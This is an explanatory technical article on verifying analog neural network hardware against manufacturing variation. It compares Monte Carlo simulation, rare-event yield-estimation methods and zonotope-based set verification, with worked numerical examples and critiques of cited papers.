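# Formal verification and Monte Carlo simulation for checking neural networks under hardware process variation

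## What varies in a neural network chip, and what has to be checked?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into a list of output numbers through many multiplications and additions. Most networks run as programs on digital processors. An analog neural network is a circuit that represents the numbers as currents or voltages and uses the way its devices conduct to add and multiply them. These circuits need very little energy, which makes them attractive for sensors and wearable devices. Process variation is any departure of manufactured devices from their designed properties. Because of it, no two transistors are exactly alike, and each chip computes a slightly different function from the one its designers trained.

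Designers want to know before manufacture whether the chips will work despite variation in their devices. They usually check this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws the device properties at random, simulates the resulting chip, and repeats this many times. Each simulated chip is one Monte Carlo sample. In 2025 researchers in Frankfurt, Hannover and Munich published a different approach for analog networks, called set-based formal verification. It covers all variations within stated limits at once and computes a region that contains every possible output.

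### How an analog circuit computes a layer

In an ordinary network layer, each neuron multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the result. This function is usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

*Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks With Device Mismatch Variations* (Abu-Haeyeh, Bartelsmeier and colleagues, 2025) uses a neuron circuit that computes with currents in the nanoampere range. The circuit is designed for a 130-nanometre process in CMOS, the ordinary transistor technology of computer chips, and runs on 1.2 volts. Addition needs almost no circuitry. The weighted input currents and a bias current set by an 8-bit code flow into one node, and by Kirchhoff's current law the current leaving the node equals their sum.

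That sum enters a current mirror, a group of transistors with their gates tied together. The current through the input transistor sets the shared gate voltage, so an output transistor with the same width-to-length ratio passes the same current, and one with half the ratio passes half as much. The input transistor conducts in only one direction, so a negative sum produces no output, and the input side serves as the ReLU. The output side has five transistors with relative sizes 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Five stored bits switch them on or off, which gives any multiplier from 0 to 1.9375 in steps of 1/16. For negative weights, a sixth bit routes the result through another mirror that reverses the current's direction.

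A current of 50 nA represents the number 1. Suppose currents of 60 and −20 nA meet at the node. Their sum, 40 nA, passes through the ReLU. A weight of 1.25 then switches on the transistors of size 1 and 1/4, which scale the current to 50 nA for the next neuron. If the second current were −80 nA, the sum would be negative and the output would be zero. Because the ReLU comes before the weight in this design, the first layer needs a modified circuit that lets negative inputs through. That circuit has more transistors, and its output varies more.

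All of this relies on the transistors in a current mirror being alike. If the output side passes 4% too much current, a weight designed to be 1.25 becomes 1.3.

Compute-in-memory hardware does the multiplication inside a memory array. *On the Reliability of Computing-in-Memory Accelerators for Deep Neural Networks* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2022) describes the usual layout, a crossbar of horizontal and vertical wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Each cell stores a weight as a conductance g. A voltage V on the row drives a current V·g through the cell, and the column wire collects the total current I = V₁g₁ + V₂g₂ + …, which is the weighted sum. Digital circuits outside the array add the bias and apply the activation function. The conductances vary because identical programming pulses leave different cells at different values. Writing and checking each cell repeatedly brings the error below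 1%. This is slow, but acceptable for a chip that only ever runs one trained network.

Transistors in digital chips vary in the same way, but the effect is different. A digital circuit reads every signal as a 0 or a 1, so a transistor that is slightly off still delivers the right bit, only a little sooner or later, and a weight stored as 37 stays 37. Errors appear when designers lower the supply voltage to save energy and use up the safety margin. A sum may then not settle before the clock captures it. *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization* (2026) describes the resulting errors as large and dependent on the data. Memory cells also fail, and *MATIC* (2017), which presents a method for training networks around such failures, links them to mismatch inside the cell. Below the minimum reliable voltage, the probability of failure rises exponentially,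 and the pattern of bad cells differs from chip to chip, according to *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020). *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) models the worst case, in which a faulty cell always flips its bit. One flipped bit can move an 8-bit weight by half its range. Analog variation differs from these errors because it slightly shifts practically every weight on the chip at once.

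### Shared variation and device mismatch

Process variation has two parts. Shared variation moves all devices on a chip together, for example when a whole wafer has a slightly thick oxide layer. Device mismatch is the random difference between nominally identical devices on the same chip, caused by microscopic scatter in doping, oxide thickness and dimensions. Some sources use "process variation" only for the shared part, including IEEE's undated topic page *Transistor Mismatch* and a paper on verifying analog networks by Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026). The difference in usage matters because a proof that covers one part establishes nothing about the other.

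The two parts behave differently in a sum. Suppose a node adds 100 equal currents, each with a typical error of 10%. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel, and the total is typically off by 1%. If all the currents share one error, the total is typically off by 10%. Shared variation also distorts the weights relative to one another. In the simulations in the 2026 paper by Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues, the distribution of the output differed for each of the 64 weight codes, because different codes switch on different groups of transistors. Shared variation can therefore change which of a network's outputs is largest, which would not happen if it multiplied every output by the same factor.

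For mismatch there is a well-known scaling rule, which Marcel Pelgrom and colleagues published in 1989. It concerns the threshold voltage, roughly the gate voltage at which a transistor turns on. If W and L are the width and length of the gate, the standard deviation of the threshold voltage among neighbouring transistors is

σ(V_T) = A / √(W·L)

where A is a constant of the manufacturing process. Mismatch thus falls with the square root of device area. Sheikholeslami (2015), in *Process Variation and Pelgrom's Law*, gives the intuition: a wide transistor is equivalent to N narrow ones side by side, its threshold is the average of their N independent thresholds, and the variance of an average of N independent numbers is N times smaller. Four times the area turns a 6 mV spread into 3 mV. The price is a bigger chip with more capacitance to charge. Larger transistors also do nothing for the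 shared part, because averaging cannot remove an error that all the pieces have in common.

IEEE notes that below 65 nm other effects, such as rough gate edges and the discreteness of dopant atoms, add variability that the rule's original model leaves out. The 130 nm neuron is well above that size. 't Hart and colleagues measured transistors in a commercial 40 nm process and found that the scaling was still valid, even at 4.2 kelvin.

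### Why circuits below threshold are sensitive

The nanoampere currents that make these networks so frugal flow when the gate voltage is below the threshold. A transistor there is not fully off. It passes a small current that depends exponentially on the gap between the two voltages:

I = I₀ · exp((V_GS − V_T) / (n·U_T))

Here V_GS is the voltage between gate and source, I₀ is a constant of the device, and U_T is the thermal voltage, about 26 mV at room temperature. The slope factor n expresses how weakly the gate controls the channel (1 would be ideal). With n = 1.3, the product n·U_T is about 34 mV, so a threshold 5 mV too low multiplies the current by exp(5/34), or about 1.16, an error of 16%. *The Reciprocal τ-Cell* (Jin and Chaffey, 2026) uses n = 1.5 for its own subthreshold network circuit, which reduces the error to 14%. Above threshold, the same 5 mV has a much smaller effect. In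 Sheikholeslami's worked example, the gate is 200 mV above threshold and the current grows with the square of that distance, so 5 mV changes the current by 5%.

The exponential also makes the errors asymmetric. A threshold 15 mV too low raises the current by 56%, and one 15 mV too high cuts it by 36%. *Precise neural network computation with imprecise analog devices* (2016) points to the same exponential effect in a network built from subthreshold current mirrors. Moving above threshold only partly solves the problem, and *Bottom-up and top-down approaches for the design of neuromorphic processing systems* (2021) calls mismatch critical there too. Designers of subthreshold circuits commonly treat the threshold voltage as the dominant source of mismatch, as *A nA-Range Area-Efficient Sub-100-ppm/°C Peaking Current Reference Using Forward Body Biasing* (2024) does for a nanoampere current source.

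In a current mirror, a threshold difference between the two transistors multiplies the copied current by a fixed factor, so the error should grow in proportion to the output. Monte Carlo simulations of the neuron in the 2025 paper by Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues show this proportional growth until the output saturates near 300 nA.

How much accuracy a whole network loses depends on the design. Jin and Chaffey trained a small network in software to distinguish three iris species, copied the weights into a simulated circuit of about 600 transistors, and gave the transistors random threshold offsets. Their transistors were rather large, 4 by 8 micrometres, and the process model predicts about 1.3 mV of mismatch at that size. With that much mismatch, the circuit classified 93.3% of the test flowers correctly. At 3 mV, the median over ten simulated chips was 86.7%. At 5 mV, which by Pelgrom's law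 corresponds to transistors with about a fifteenth of the area, the median fell to 76.7% and the worst chip's accuracy was 53%. The test set had only 30 flowers, so each one changes the accuracy by more than three percentage points, but the downward trend is clear enough.

*Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits* (Pandey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit that tolerates mismatch far better. This digit classifier of 1,247 transistors lost little accuracy over a more than tenfold increase in mismatch, with 10 mV as the reference level. After training, only 18% of its gate voltages were below the threshold voltage. That probably explains part of the difference, although the two circuits differ in nearly every other way.

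### The object to check

We can write any of these chips as a function f(x, p), where x is the input, which changes with every use, and p is a list of variation parameters. Each parameter is a number that describes one source of variation, such as the threshold voltage of a particular transistor. The factory in effect draws p once for each chip, and p then stays fixed. Electrical noise is not part of p because it changes from moment to moment.

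The length of p depends on the kind of variation being studied. The transistors in the 130 nm neuron have more than 50 model parameters, but for shared variation, Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues (2026) find by sensitivity analysis that two of them describe the output well and a small third term covers the rest. Device-level mismatch does not allow this reduction. Pandey and colleagues draw a separate threshold and strength for every transistor, so their largest network, with 13,664 transistors, has 27,328 parameters. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues (2025) shorten the list by giving each neuron a single mismatch term, a modelling decision that needs supporting evidence.

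The chip also needs a specification. For classification the network has one output per class and its answer is the class with the largest output. If c is the correct class for the input x, the specification is

f_c(x, p) > f_j(x, p) for every other class j.

The outputs can change a lot without violating this requirement, as long as the correct one remains the highest. A network with a single output needs a threshold instead, and the tumour classifier in the 2026 paper uses 0.5.

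Given f and the specification, one can ask three different questions, which discussions of robustness often conflate. The first is what the average accuracy over chips is, which Pandey and colleagues report for five mismatch draws. The second is what the yield is, meaning the fraction of manufactured chips that meet the specification. The third is whether every chip in a given set meets it. If a specification demands 90% accuracy, and 95 chips in a batch of 100 classify 98% of inputs correctly while the other 5 classify only 60% correctly, the average accuracy is 96.1%, but a buyer who installs one of those 5 chips still gets 60%. The yield is 95%, and the answer to the third question is no.

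Monte Carlo simulation estimates the average and the yield directly, with a sampling error that shrinks as the number of samples grows. Set-based verification checks whether every chip within a variation set meets the specification. The variation set is a chosen range of p, such as three standard deviations (three sigma) either side of nominal. The method computes an enclosure, a set containing every output the model can produce over that range and usually some that it cannot. If the correct output's lowest value in the enclosure exceeds every other output's highest value, the specification holds for the entire variation set. If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist of outputs that no chip would produce.

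Such a method is sound if every property it reports as verified holds for the model it was given. Monte Carlo studies of analog networks typically rely on transistor-level simulation, in which a program such as SPICE or Cadence Spectre solves the circuit equations for every transistor. The verifiers use a fitted model, a simple formula for a neuron's output that researchers fit to transistor-level simulations of one or two neurons. A proof about the formula applies to the circuit only if there is conformance, meaning that the model's enclosure contains all behaviour recorded from the real circuit or its detailed simulation.

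Formal verification results are usually reported as verified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the method proves are classified correctly under every variation in the variation set. This is a much stricter measure than ordinary accuracy. Suppose ten chips each misclassify a different one of ten test inputs. Each chip is 90% accurate, so the average accuracy is also 90%. But no input is classified correctly on all ten chips, so the verified accuracy is zero, even with a perfect verifier.

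## How does Monte Carlo simulation work, and what can a given number of samples show?

A Monte Carlo study begins with a statistical model from the foundry, the company that manufactures the chips. The model gives the distribution of the variation parameters for each type of device. The simulator draws the shared part once per chip and the mismatch part separately for every transistor, which gives a complete set of parameters p. It then solves the circuit equations for an input x and records the output f(x, p). A script compares the output with the specification and records a pass or a failure. The simulator then repeats the process with a new draw.

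### Virtual instances in the BrainScaleS design flow

The draws come from a random number generator whose seed determines all of them, so running the simulation again with the same seed reproduces the same devices, including their flaws. *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (Grübl, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2019) applies this to BrainScaleS, a family of chips from Heidelberg University whose analog circuits imitate spiking nerve cells. The paper calls a circuit with a fixed seed a "virtual instance". Its Python program takes a circuit from the design database, runs it in Cadence Spectre and reads back the results. A script can therefore measure a virtual instance, change its settings and measure it again, as an engineer would with a real chip.

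Grübl and colleagues' worked example is the synapse driver, which sends input pulses to a row of synapses. Mismatch makes some drivers too strong and others too weak, and each driver has a 4-bit setting to correct this. The team simulated the driver together with a synapse, a model of the long wire between them and an idealised neuron. For each of 128 virtual instances, a script sent in a regular train of spikes, measured the offset and adjusted the setting by binary search, which needs about four steps for 16 possible values. After manufacture, the team ran the same procedure on 128 real drivers and found distributions of offsets very similar to the simulated ones. This is good evidence that the foundry's model is accurate for this circuit in this 65-nanometre process. The method depends on good models, as the team acknowledges.

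In *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing*, Schemmel, Billaudelle and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to a complete neuron circuit with 24 analog bias settings. They measured how each virtual neuron's settings relate to the parameters of the neuron equations, then looked up the settings that should produce a given firing pattern.

Calibration can raise yield because a chip that misses the specification as manufactured may meet it after calibration. A Monte Carlo study that omits this step counts such chips as failures. But calibration doesn't remove every error. Schemmel and colleagues trained a digit classifier that reached 97.43% accuracy in software and 92.48% on a real, calibrated chip. They attribute the loss mostly to remaining differences between devices, although the move to 6-bit weights and 5-bit inputs may have contributed.

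A virtual instance in these Heidelberg studies is one driver or one neuron, while the full chip has 512 neurons and about 130,000 synapses. The studies did not simulate 128 whole chips at transistor level.

### What n samples show

Suppose a manufactured chip fails with probability P, and n independently sampled chips all pass. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − P)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on P is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

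(1 − P)ⁿ = 0.05, so P = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A thousand clean samples thus bound the failure probability at 0.3%. A bound of one in a million takes 3 million clean samples, and one in a billion takes 3 billion. The 3/n approximation is a little too high for very small n. For ten clean samples it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. If one of the n chips fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two failures it is about 6.3/n. The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure probability were above the bound, fewer than one study in twenty would find so few failures.

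The number of variation parameters does not appear in this derivation. Each sampled chip, whether it has two parameters or 27,328, contributes a single pass or failure, and these results behave like tosses of a biased coin. A systematic search that tried every combination of just a high and a low value for 100 parameters would take 2¹⁰⁰ simulations, about 10³⁰. Monte Carlo avoids this growth because it estimates the probability of failure without covering the parameter space. Even 100,000 passes without a failure do not rule out failing chips, and they give no information about where in the parameter space such chips would lie or how badly they would behave. More devices make each simulation slower but don't change how many simulations the bound requires.

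The bound does require independent draws from the right distribution, and it is easy to violate this by counting images instead of chips. Suppose 5% of a design's chips misclassify nearly everything and the rest are perfect. A designer who samples one chip and tests it on 100 images has a 95% chance of seeing 100 correct answers. If the designer counts these as 100 samples, the rule gives a bound of 3% on the failure rate, below the true 5%. All 100 tests used the same p, so n is 1 for estimating how many chips fail. Testing more images would measure that chip's accuracy more precisely, but the designer has to sample more chips to learn how they differ.

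Fixed seeds can mislead in a similar way. Calibrating each virtual instance separately is legitimate, because the factory or the user will do the same with each real chip. But if designers also change the circuit until all 128 of their virtual instances pass, those instances are no longer independent evidence about the final design. The designers need fresh seeds for the final count. If all 128 new instances pass, the bound on the failure rate would be 2.3%.

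Estimating a failure rate P takes many more samples than bounding it, because it requires observing failures. On average, 100/P samples produce 100 failures, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the estimate has a relative standard error of about 10%. By the usual normal approximation, the estimate then falls within 10% of the true rate only about two-thirds of the time, and reaching 90% confidence takes about 270/P samples. *HOLMES* (Xing, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the yield of memory circuits, gives 100/P samples as sufficient for 90% accuracy with 90% confidence, which is too few by this approximation.

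Designers who can't run that many simulations often extrapolate. *A Novel Variation-Aware Mixed-Signal Verification Methodology to achieve High-Sigma Variation coverage*, by Galambos and Vishwakarma, describes an analog-to-digital converter for car radar. The design team simulated a critical part of it 200 times at each combination of process type, supply voltage and temperature, for 3,200 runs in all. They wanted to know the part's behaviour at 4 sigma, a level that a Gaussian quantity exceeds about once in 32,000 draws, but 200 runs without a failure bound the failure rate at only 1.5%. So they fitted a distribution to the results and extrapolated its tail. A later analysis with a machine-learning tool showed that the tail was not Gaussian and that the extrapolation would have been inaccurate. According to the paper, the tool needed 6,590 times fewer simulations than plain Monte Carlo at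 4 sigma. That figure deserves some caution, because one of the two authors worked for the tool's vendor and the team had considered plain Monte Carlo impractical to run at that level.

### Methods for rare failures

Engineers who design static random-access memory (SRAM), the ordinary memory on digital chips, have long faced this problem. A chip may contain millions of copies of one memory cell, so each copy must fail extremely rarely. Most methods for rare failures come from this field or from structural reliability.

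Importance sampling draws chips from a different distribution, the proposal, under which failures are common, and corrects for this afterwards. If φ(p) is the foundry's probability density and g(p) the density of the proposal, each sample gets the weight φ(p)/g(p), and the estimate is

P ≈ (1/n) · Σ I(pᵢ) · φ(pᵢ)/g(pᵢ)

where I is 1 for a failing chip and 0 for a passing one. Take a circuit with one Gaussian parameter that fails beyond +4 sigma. The failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and plain Monte Carlo needs about 3.2 million samples for a standard error of 10%. If the designer moves the centre of the distribution to 4 sigma, half of the samples fail. A sample right at the boundary gets the weight e⁻⁸, or about 1/3,000, because the proposal makes it that much more common than it really is. About 450 samples now give the same 10%.

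With many parameters, it is hard to know where to move the centre. A common choice is the failing point closest to the nominal design, which is the most probable one because a Gaussian density falls with distance. *Beyond the Yield Barrier* (2024) describes methods of this kind as a de facto industry standard. They work best if a single failure region dominates. Suppose the circuit in the example also fails below −4 sigma. Samples centred on +4 sigma will almost never land there, so the estimate is half the true value, with no sign of the error in the samples. This is a concern for neural networks because a ten-class network can get each image wrong in nine ways, and there is no obvious reason why one of them should dominate.

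Subset simulation splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. To estimate a failure probability of one in a million, it first finds the worst 10% of random chips. From these it generates new chips that are at least as bad, picks the worst 10% again, and so on. Six steps of one in ten multiply to 10⁻⁶, and with 1,000 samples per step the total is about 6,000 simulations. The new chips are generated by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes small random changes to existing chips and keeps only results that are at least as bad as the current threshold. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) tests this in 1,000 dimensions, and the advantage over direct Monte Carlo grows as failures become rarer. However, the failure region in that test is a half-space, which is among the easiest cases in 1,000 dimensions. The method needs an output that shows how close a chip is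 to failing, such as the gap between the correct class and its nearest rival. The 3/n rule does not apply because successive samples resemble one another. Too few samples per step can also make the estimate badly wrong, according to *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025).

*A Review of Bayesian Methods in Electronic Design Automation* (2023) describes scaled-sigma sampling, which increases all the variation by multiplying every sigma by each of several factors in turn, with an ordinary Monte Carlo run at each setting. A formula fitted to the resulting failure rates then gives the rate at the true sigma. If a failure has a probability of one in a million and depends on a single Gaussian quantity, doubling sigma raises the probability to about 0.9%, which a few thousand runs can measure. The method assumes that the variation is Gaussian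 or truncated Gaussian and that the fitted curve holds all the way back to the true sigma. The curve may not hold that far, because a transistor with twice the normal deviation may fail for a reason that never arises in a real chip.

Statistical blockade reduces the number of simulations by filtering out parameter draws that are unlikely to give extreme outputs. A classifier learns to identify these draws from an initial Monte Carlo run. The computer then generates a very large number of new draws, which takes almost no computation, and simulates only those the classifier accepts. Finally, it fits a distribution for extreme values to the simulated tail. If the classifier blocks a kind of failure that was missing from the initial run, the final estimate will not include it.

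The binomial bound for plain Monte Carlo holds for any circuit, whatever the shape of its failure region. All four faster methods lose this generality because they depend on assumptions about that shape, and a designer usually can't check these assumptions without running the simulations that the method was supposed to avoid.

### Why importance weights degenerate

The weight φ/g is a ratio of two densities. If the parameters are independent, it is a product with one factor per parameter, so small errors in the factors compound. Typically, one sample then has an enormous weight and the others have almost no effect on the estimate. The usual measure of this imbalance is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals n if all the weights w are equal and falls to 1 if a single weight dominates. *Importance Sampling* (2015) cites a proof that, in a standard high-dimensional setting, the effective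 sample size falls to 1 unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows more generally that roughly exp(D) samples are both necessary and sufficient, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the proposal lies from the distribution it should imitate. For two Gaussians of unit width, D is half the squared distance between their centres. If the proposal's centre is off by 0.2 sigma in each of 100 parameters, D is 2 and the method needs on the order of 7 samples. With 1,152 parameters, D is 23 and it needs about 10 billion.

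*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) stresses that distributions only tend to lie further apart in higher-dimensional spaces, so high dimension alone does not cause the collapse. If we add 999 irrelevant parameters to the one-parameter example and the proposal doesn't change their distributions, the weights stay the same and 450 samples are still enough. Importance sampling can therefore work on a circuit with a thousand transistors if failure depends on a few directions in parameter space that the designer can find. It works poorly if every transistor contributes a little, which seems more likely in an analog network, where each output is the sum of hundreds of slightly wrong currents.

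### Recent results on yield estimation

Research since 2025 has concentrated on finding the failure region with fewer simulations. Xing, Zhou and colleagues use TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables of data. Without further training, it uses the circuits simulated so far, labelled as pass or fail, to predict which untried parameter combinations will probably fail. The method centres the proposal on the 50 most promising candidates and stretches it in the directions they spread. It also draws a share of the samples from the foundry's original distribution, which limits the weights. If half the samples come from that distribution, no weight can exceed 2.

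*Breaking the Tuning Barrier* (Xing, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses TabPFN to predict the circuit's performance directly. For the largest circuits in the paper, a preliminary step reduces 1,152 parameters to about 48 that matter.

Both papers test read delays in SRAM arrays in a 45 nm process and compare their estimates with plain Monte Carlo. The last column below gives the standard error of each Monte Carlo estimate, calculated from the number of failures in that run.

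| Paper | Parameters | Failure rate | Simulations | Reported error | Monte Carlo samples | Standard error of reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing, Zhou and colleagues | 108 | 3.61% | 1,700 | 0.3% | 100,000 | 1.6% |
| Xing, Zhou and colleagues | 576 | 1.14% | 5,050 | 1.2% | 100,000 | 2.9% |
| Xing, Zhou and colleagues | 756 | 0.88% | 3,300 | 2.7% | 70,200 | 4.0% |
| Xing, Zhou and colleagues | 864 | 0.74% | 5,600 | 0.1% | 61,000 | 4.7% |
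| Xing, Zhou and colleagues | 1,152 | 0.26% | 13,000 | 5.9% | 100,000 | 6.2% |
| Xing, Huang and colleagues | 288 | 0.66% | 170 | 8.9% | 4,100 | 19% |

The savings are large, but in every row the reported error is smaller than the uncertainty of the reference. The 0.1% error at 864 parameters must be partly luck, since the Monte Carlo run could not have measured the failure rate that precisely. The last row reports just 170 simulations, but its reference run contained only about 27 failures, so the comparison is imprecise.

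These failures are also not very rare. A rate of 0.26% corresponds to about 2.8 sigma, and much rarer failures would have needed too many simulations for a Monte Carlo comparison. Checking an estimate of one in a million to within 10% would take 100 million simulations. Published work on much rarer failures tends to use smaller circuits. *Rare event simulation for electronic circuit design* (2021) reaches probabilities around 10⁻¹⁰ with importance sampling, and its SRAM example is a single six-transistor cell with 36 parameters.

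The older methods in these comparisons did much worse than their reputation. *OpenYield* (2025), the benchmark suite behind both papers, puts the speedup from importance sampling around the nearest failing point at a factor of 100 when one failure region dominates. *OpenACM* (2026), a design tool for compute-in-memory built from SRAM, reports a factor of about 10 on its largest array, with 4,260 simulations in place of 41,500. In the tests by Xing, Zhou and colleagues the factor falls from 37 at 108 parameters to 2.5 at 1,152, where the listed estimate is also 42% too low. (The paper gives this error as 67.8%, which does not match its own numbers.)

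Another method, OPT, converged to a failure rate of 0.001% for the array with 756 parameters, nearly 800 times below the Monte Carlo value. Its stopping rule checks only whether the estimate has stopped changing, so it did not detect the error. Xing, Huang and colleagues changed the settings of four older methods by up to 20% and saw errors from 11% to 346% on the same circuit. An engineer with a new circuit and no Monte Carlo reference could not tell which of these results to believe.

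### Monte Carlo on simplified models of large networks

Transistor-level simulation of a large network takes too long to repeat thousands of times. Researchers therefore replace the circuit with a behavioural model, which runs the network as ordinary software and perturbs the weights according to a statistical description of the devices. Two open-source tools for this are CrossSim, from Sandia National Laboratories, and IBM's Analog Hardware Acceleration Kit. Both simulate the matrix multiplications of a crossbar numerically and can add device errors and the limited precision of the converters at its edges. One Monte Carlo sample then takes about as much computation as running the test set through a slightly altered network.

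In *Uncertainty Modeling of Emerging Device based Computing-in-Memory Neural Accelerators*, Yan, Juan and colleagues (2021) trained LeNet, a small image classifier, on handwritten digits. They then picked one test image and added independent Gaussian noise to every weight, basing the size of the noise on measurements of physical devices. Over 10,000 noise draws, the change in each of the ten outputs followed a nearly Gaussian distribution, and the same held for other networks with up to 110 layers. This good fit hardly tests the tail, because only about 13 of 10,000 Gaussian draws lie more than 3 sigma above the mean. Estimating the mean and spread from a few hundred samples and using them to calculate the chance of a misclassification can therefore give a wrong answer, as the radar converter shows. The noise model also leaves out shared variation.

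The 3/n rule also applies to behavioural samples, but it then bounds the failure probability under the behavioural model. If the real devices have correlated errors that the model lacks, a million samples without a failure won't reveal them. As with proofs about a fitted model, applying the result to real devices requires showing that the model conforms to them.

Large Monte Carlo studies are reportedly not routine, even though each sample takes little compute. *Toward Robust Neural Network Computation on Emerging Crossbar-based Hardware and Digital Systems*, a conference tutorial by Shi and Hashimoto (2024), criticises existing evaluations of compute-in-memory hardware for "Very Few MC runs" and gives the number as only 10. The slide cites no papers for this, so it is a specialist's impression rather than a survey result. Shi's own work includes exceptions. The LeNet study he co-authored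 used 10,000 draws, and his group later used 10,000 runs to measure the accuracy that 99% of chips exceed. Small numbers do occur in related work on analog networks, where Pandey and colleagues used five mismatch draws and Jin and Chaffey used ten simulated chips per mismatch level.

Whether ten runs are too few depends on what they are used to estimate. If accuracy varies from chip to chip with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, ten simulated chips estimate the average accuracy with a standard error of 1.6 points, which is often good enough to compare two designs. Ten chips are nearly useless for estimating the accuracy of the worst 1%, because the chance that they include even one such chip is less than 10%.

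## How does set-based verification bound independent device mismatch?

To build the enclosure for one input, such as an image, Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues (2025) first compute a set containing every value the first layer could take on any chip in the variation set. From this they compute a set for the second layer, and so on up to the outputs. They need a formula for the effect of mismatch on a neuron, and a way to store sets so that a computer can pass them through a layer with little computation.

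### The mismatch model

Let h′ be the designed value of a neuron, meaning the weighted sum of its inputs plus the bias. The fitted model gives the value on a manufactured chip as

h = h′ · (1 + a·e), with e anywhere in [−1, 1]

The noise symbol e stands for the neuron's unknown mismatch, and the factor a is the largest relative error that the variation set allows. Every neuron has its own e, so the set includes every combination of errors, however unlikely. The first layer has a larger a than the later layers, which all share one value, because its modified circuit varies more. The next layer applies the ReLU to h, multiplies by its own weights, and adds its biases and new noise symbols. An error proportional to the value matches the simulated neuron below saturation.

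The two factors come from Monte Carlo simulation of a circuit with two connected neurons. The outputs roughly follow a normal distribution, and the team estimates its standard deviation, sigma. The user decides how many sigma the model should cover, and an optimisation routine finds the smallest factors that achieve this. Suppose a neuron designed to deliver 50 nA has a sigma of 1.5 nA. Covering three sigma means allowing an error of up to 4.5 nA, so a is 0.09. If the user widens the range until it contains every simulated output, the model conforms to those simulations. The fit takes little more than a minute, and the same factors apply to any fully connected ReLU network built from this neuron.

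However, two connected neurons have only one connection between them, while a neuron in a real network has many. Each weight in the circuit has its own transistors, so each incoming current has its own error before the currents are summed, but the formula applies a single error to the sum. The paper's smallest example, a network that computes the exclusive-or of two inputs, shows the difference. One of its hidden neurons subtracts the second input from the first. If both inputs are 1, the sum is 0, and the formula allows no error, whatever the value of a. But if each current can be off by 10%, the sum can lie anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. The formula therefore underestimates the possible error where large positive and negative currents cancel. Where all the currents have the same sign, a single error and separate errors give the same worst case. At three sigma, the enclosures contained nearly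 all simulations of the two complete networks that the team tested, so the simplification seems to have mattered little there.

### Zonotopes

The simplest way to store a set is an interval for each neuron, with a lowest and a highest value. Interval bound propagation, a method for ordinary networks that dates from 2018, works this way. It is fast, but it loses track of which neurons depend on the same error. Take two neurons with outputs 1.0 and 0.5 and 10% mismatch:

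y₁ = 1 + 0.1e₁ and y₂ = 0.5 + 0.05e₂

Suppose the next layer computes the sum s = y₁ + y₂, which lies between 1.35 and 1.65, and the difference d = y₁ − y₂, which lies between 0.35 and 0.65. If a later neuron computes s − d, the intervals for s and d give a range from 0.70 to 1.30. But s − d equals 2y₂, which always lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The interval calculation lets y₁ be high in the sum and low in the difference at the same time, which cannot happen on any chip.

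This loss compounds from layer to layer. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) analyses it for networks whose layers only rotate their input, so that the true set never grows. With n neurons per layer, each layer still multiplies the width of the intervals by about √(2n/π). For 100 neurons the factor is 8, and after three layers the intervals are about 64 times wider than they need to be.

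A zonotope avoids the problem by keeping the noise symbols. It is a set of the form

Z = { c + e₁g₁ + … + e_p·g_p : every eᵢ in [−1, 1] }

Here c, the centre, is a list of numbers with one entry per neuron. Each generator gᵢ is a list of how far one noise symbol can move each neuron. In two dimensions, a zonotope is a polygon that looks the same after half a turn. For the two outputs above, the centre is (1, 0.5) and the generators are (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.05), so the zonotope is a rectangle.

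The weights and biases of a layer form an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix W and adds a list of numbers b. Applied to a zonotope, this map gives another zonotope, with centre W·c + b and generators W·g₁, …, W·g_p. The result is exact and takes one matrix multiplication. In the example the difference becomes

d = 0.5 + 0.1e₁ − 0.05e₂

The noise terms add up to at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15 in either direction, which again gives the range from 0.35 to 0.65. For a later neuron that computes s − d, the e₁ terms now cancel, giving the correct range of 0.9 to 1.1.

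### Adding mismatch to a zonotope

The neuron that computes the difference has mismatch of its own, say 5%. This adds an error of 0.05·d·e₃. Since d already contains e₁ and e₂, the error is a product of unknowns, and a zonotope can only store constants multiplied by single noise symbols. The method therefore replaces d in this term by the largest magnitude it can have, 0.65. The error becomes 0.0325e₃, and

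d = 0.5 + 0.1e₁ − 0.05e₂ + 0.0325e₃

lies between 0.3175 and 0.6825. If the specification requires a value above 0.25, the method has now proved it for every combination of errors in the variation set. The upper end of this range is exact, because 0.65 × 1.05 = 0.6825. The lower end is slightly pessimistic, since the lowest value the model can actually produce is 0.35 × 0.95 = 0.3325.

For a neuron whose value lies between l and u, the new generator must be a·max(|l|, |u|). The 2025 paper prints a·u instead, which is large enough only when |l| is at most u. With a = 0.1 (a 10% error) and a range from −0.6 to 0.2, the error can reach 0.06, but the printed formula allows only 0.02.

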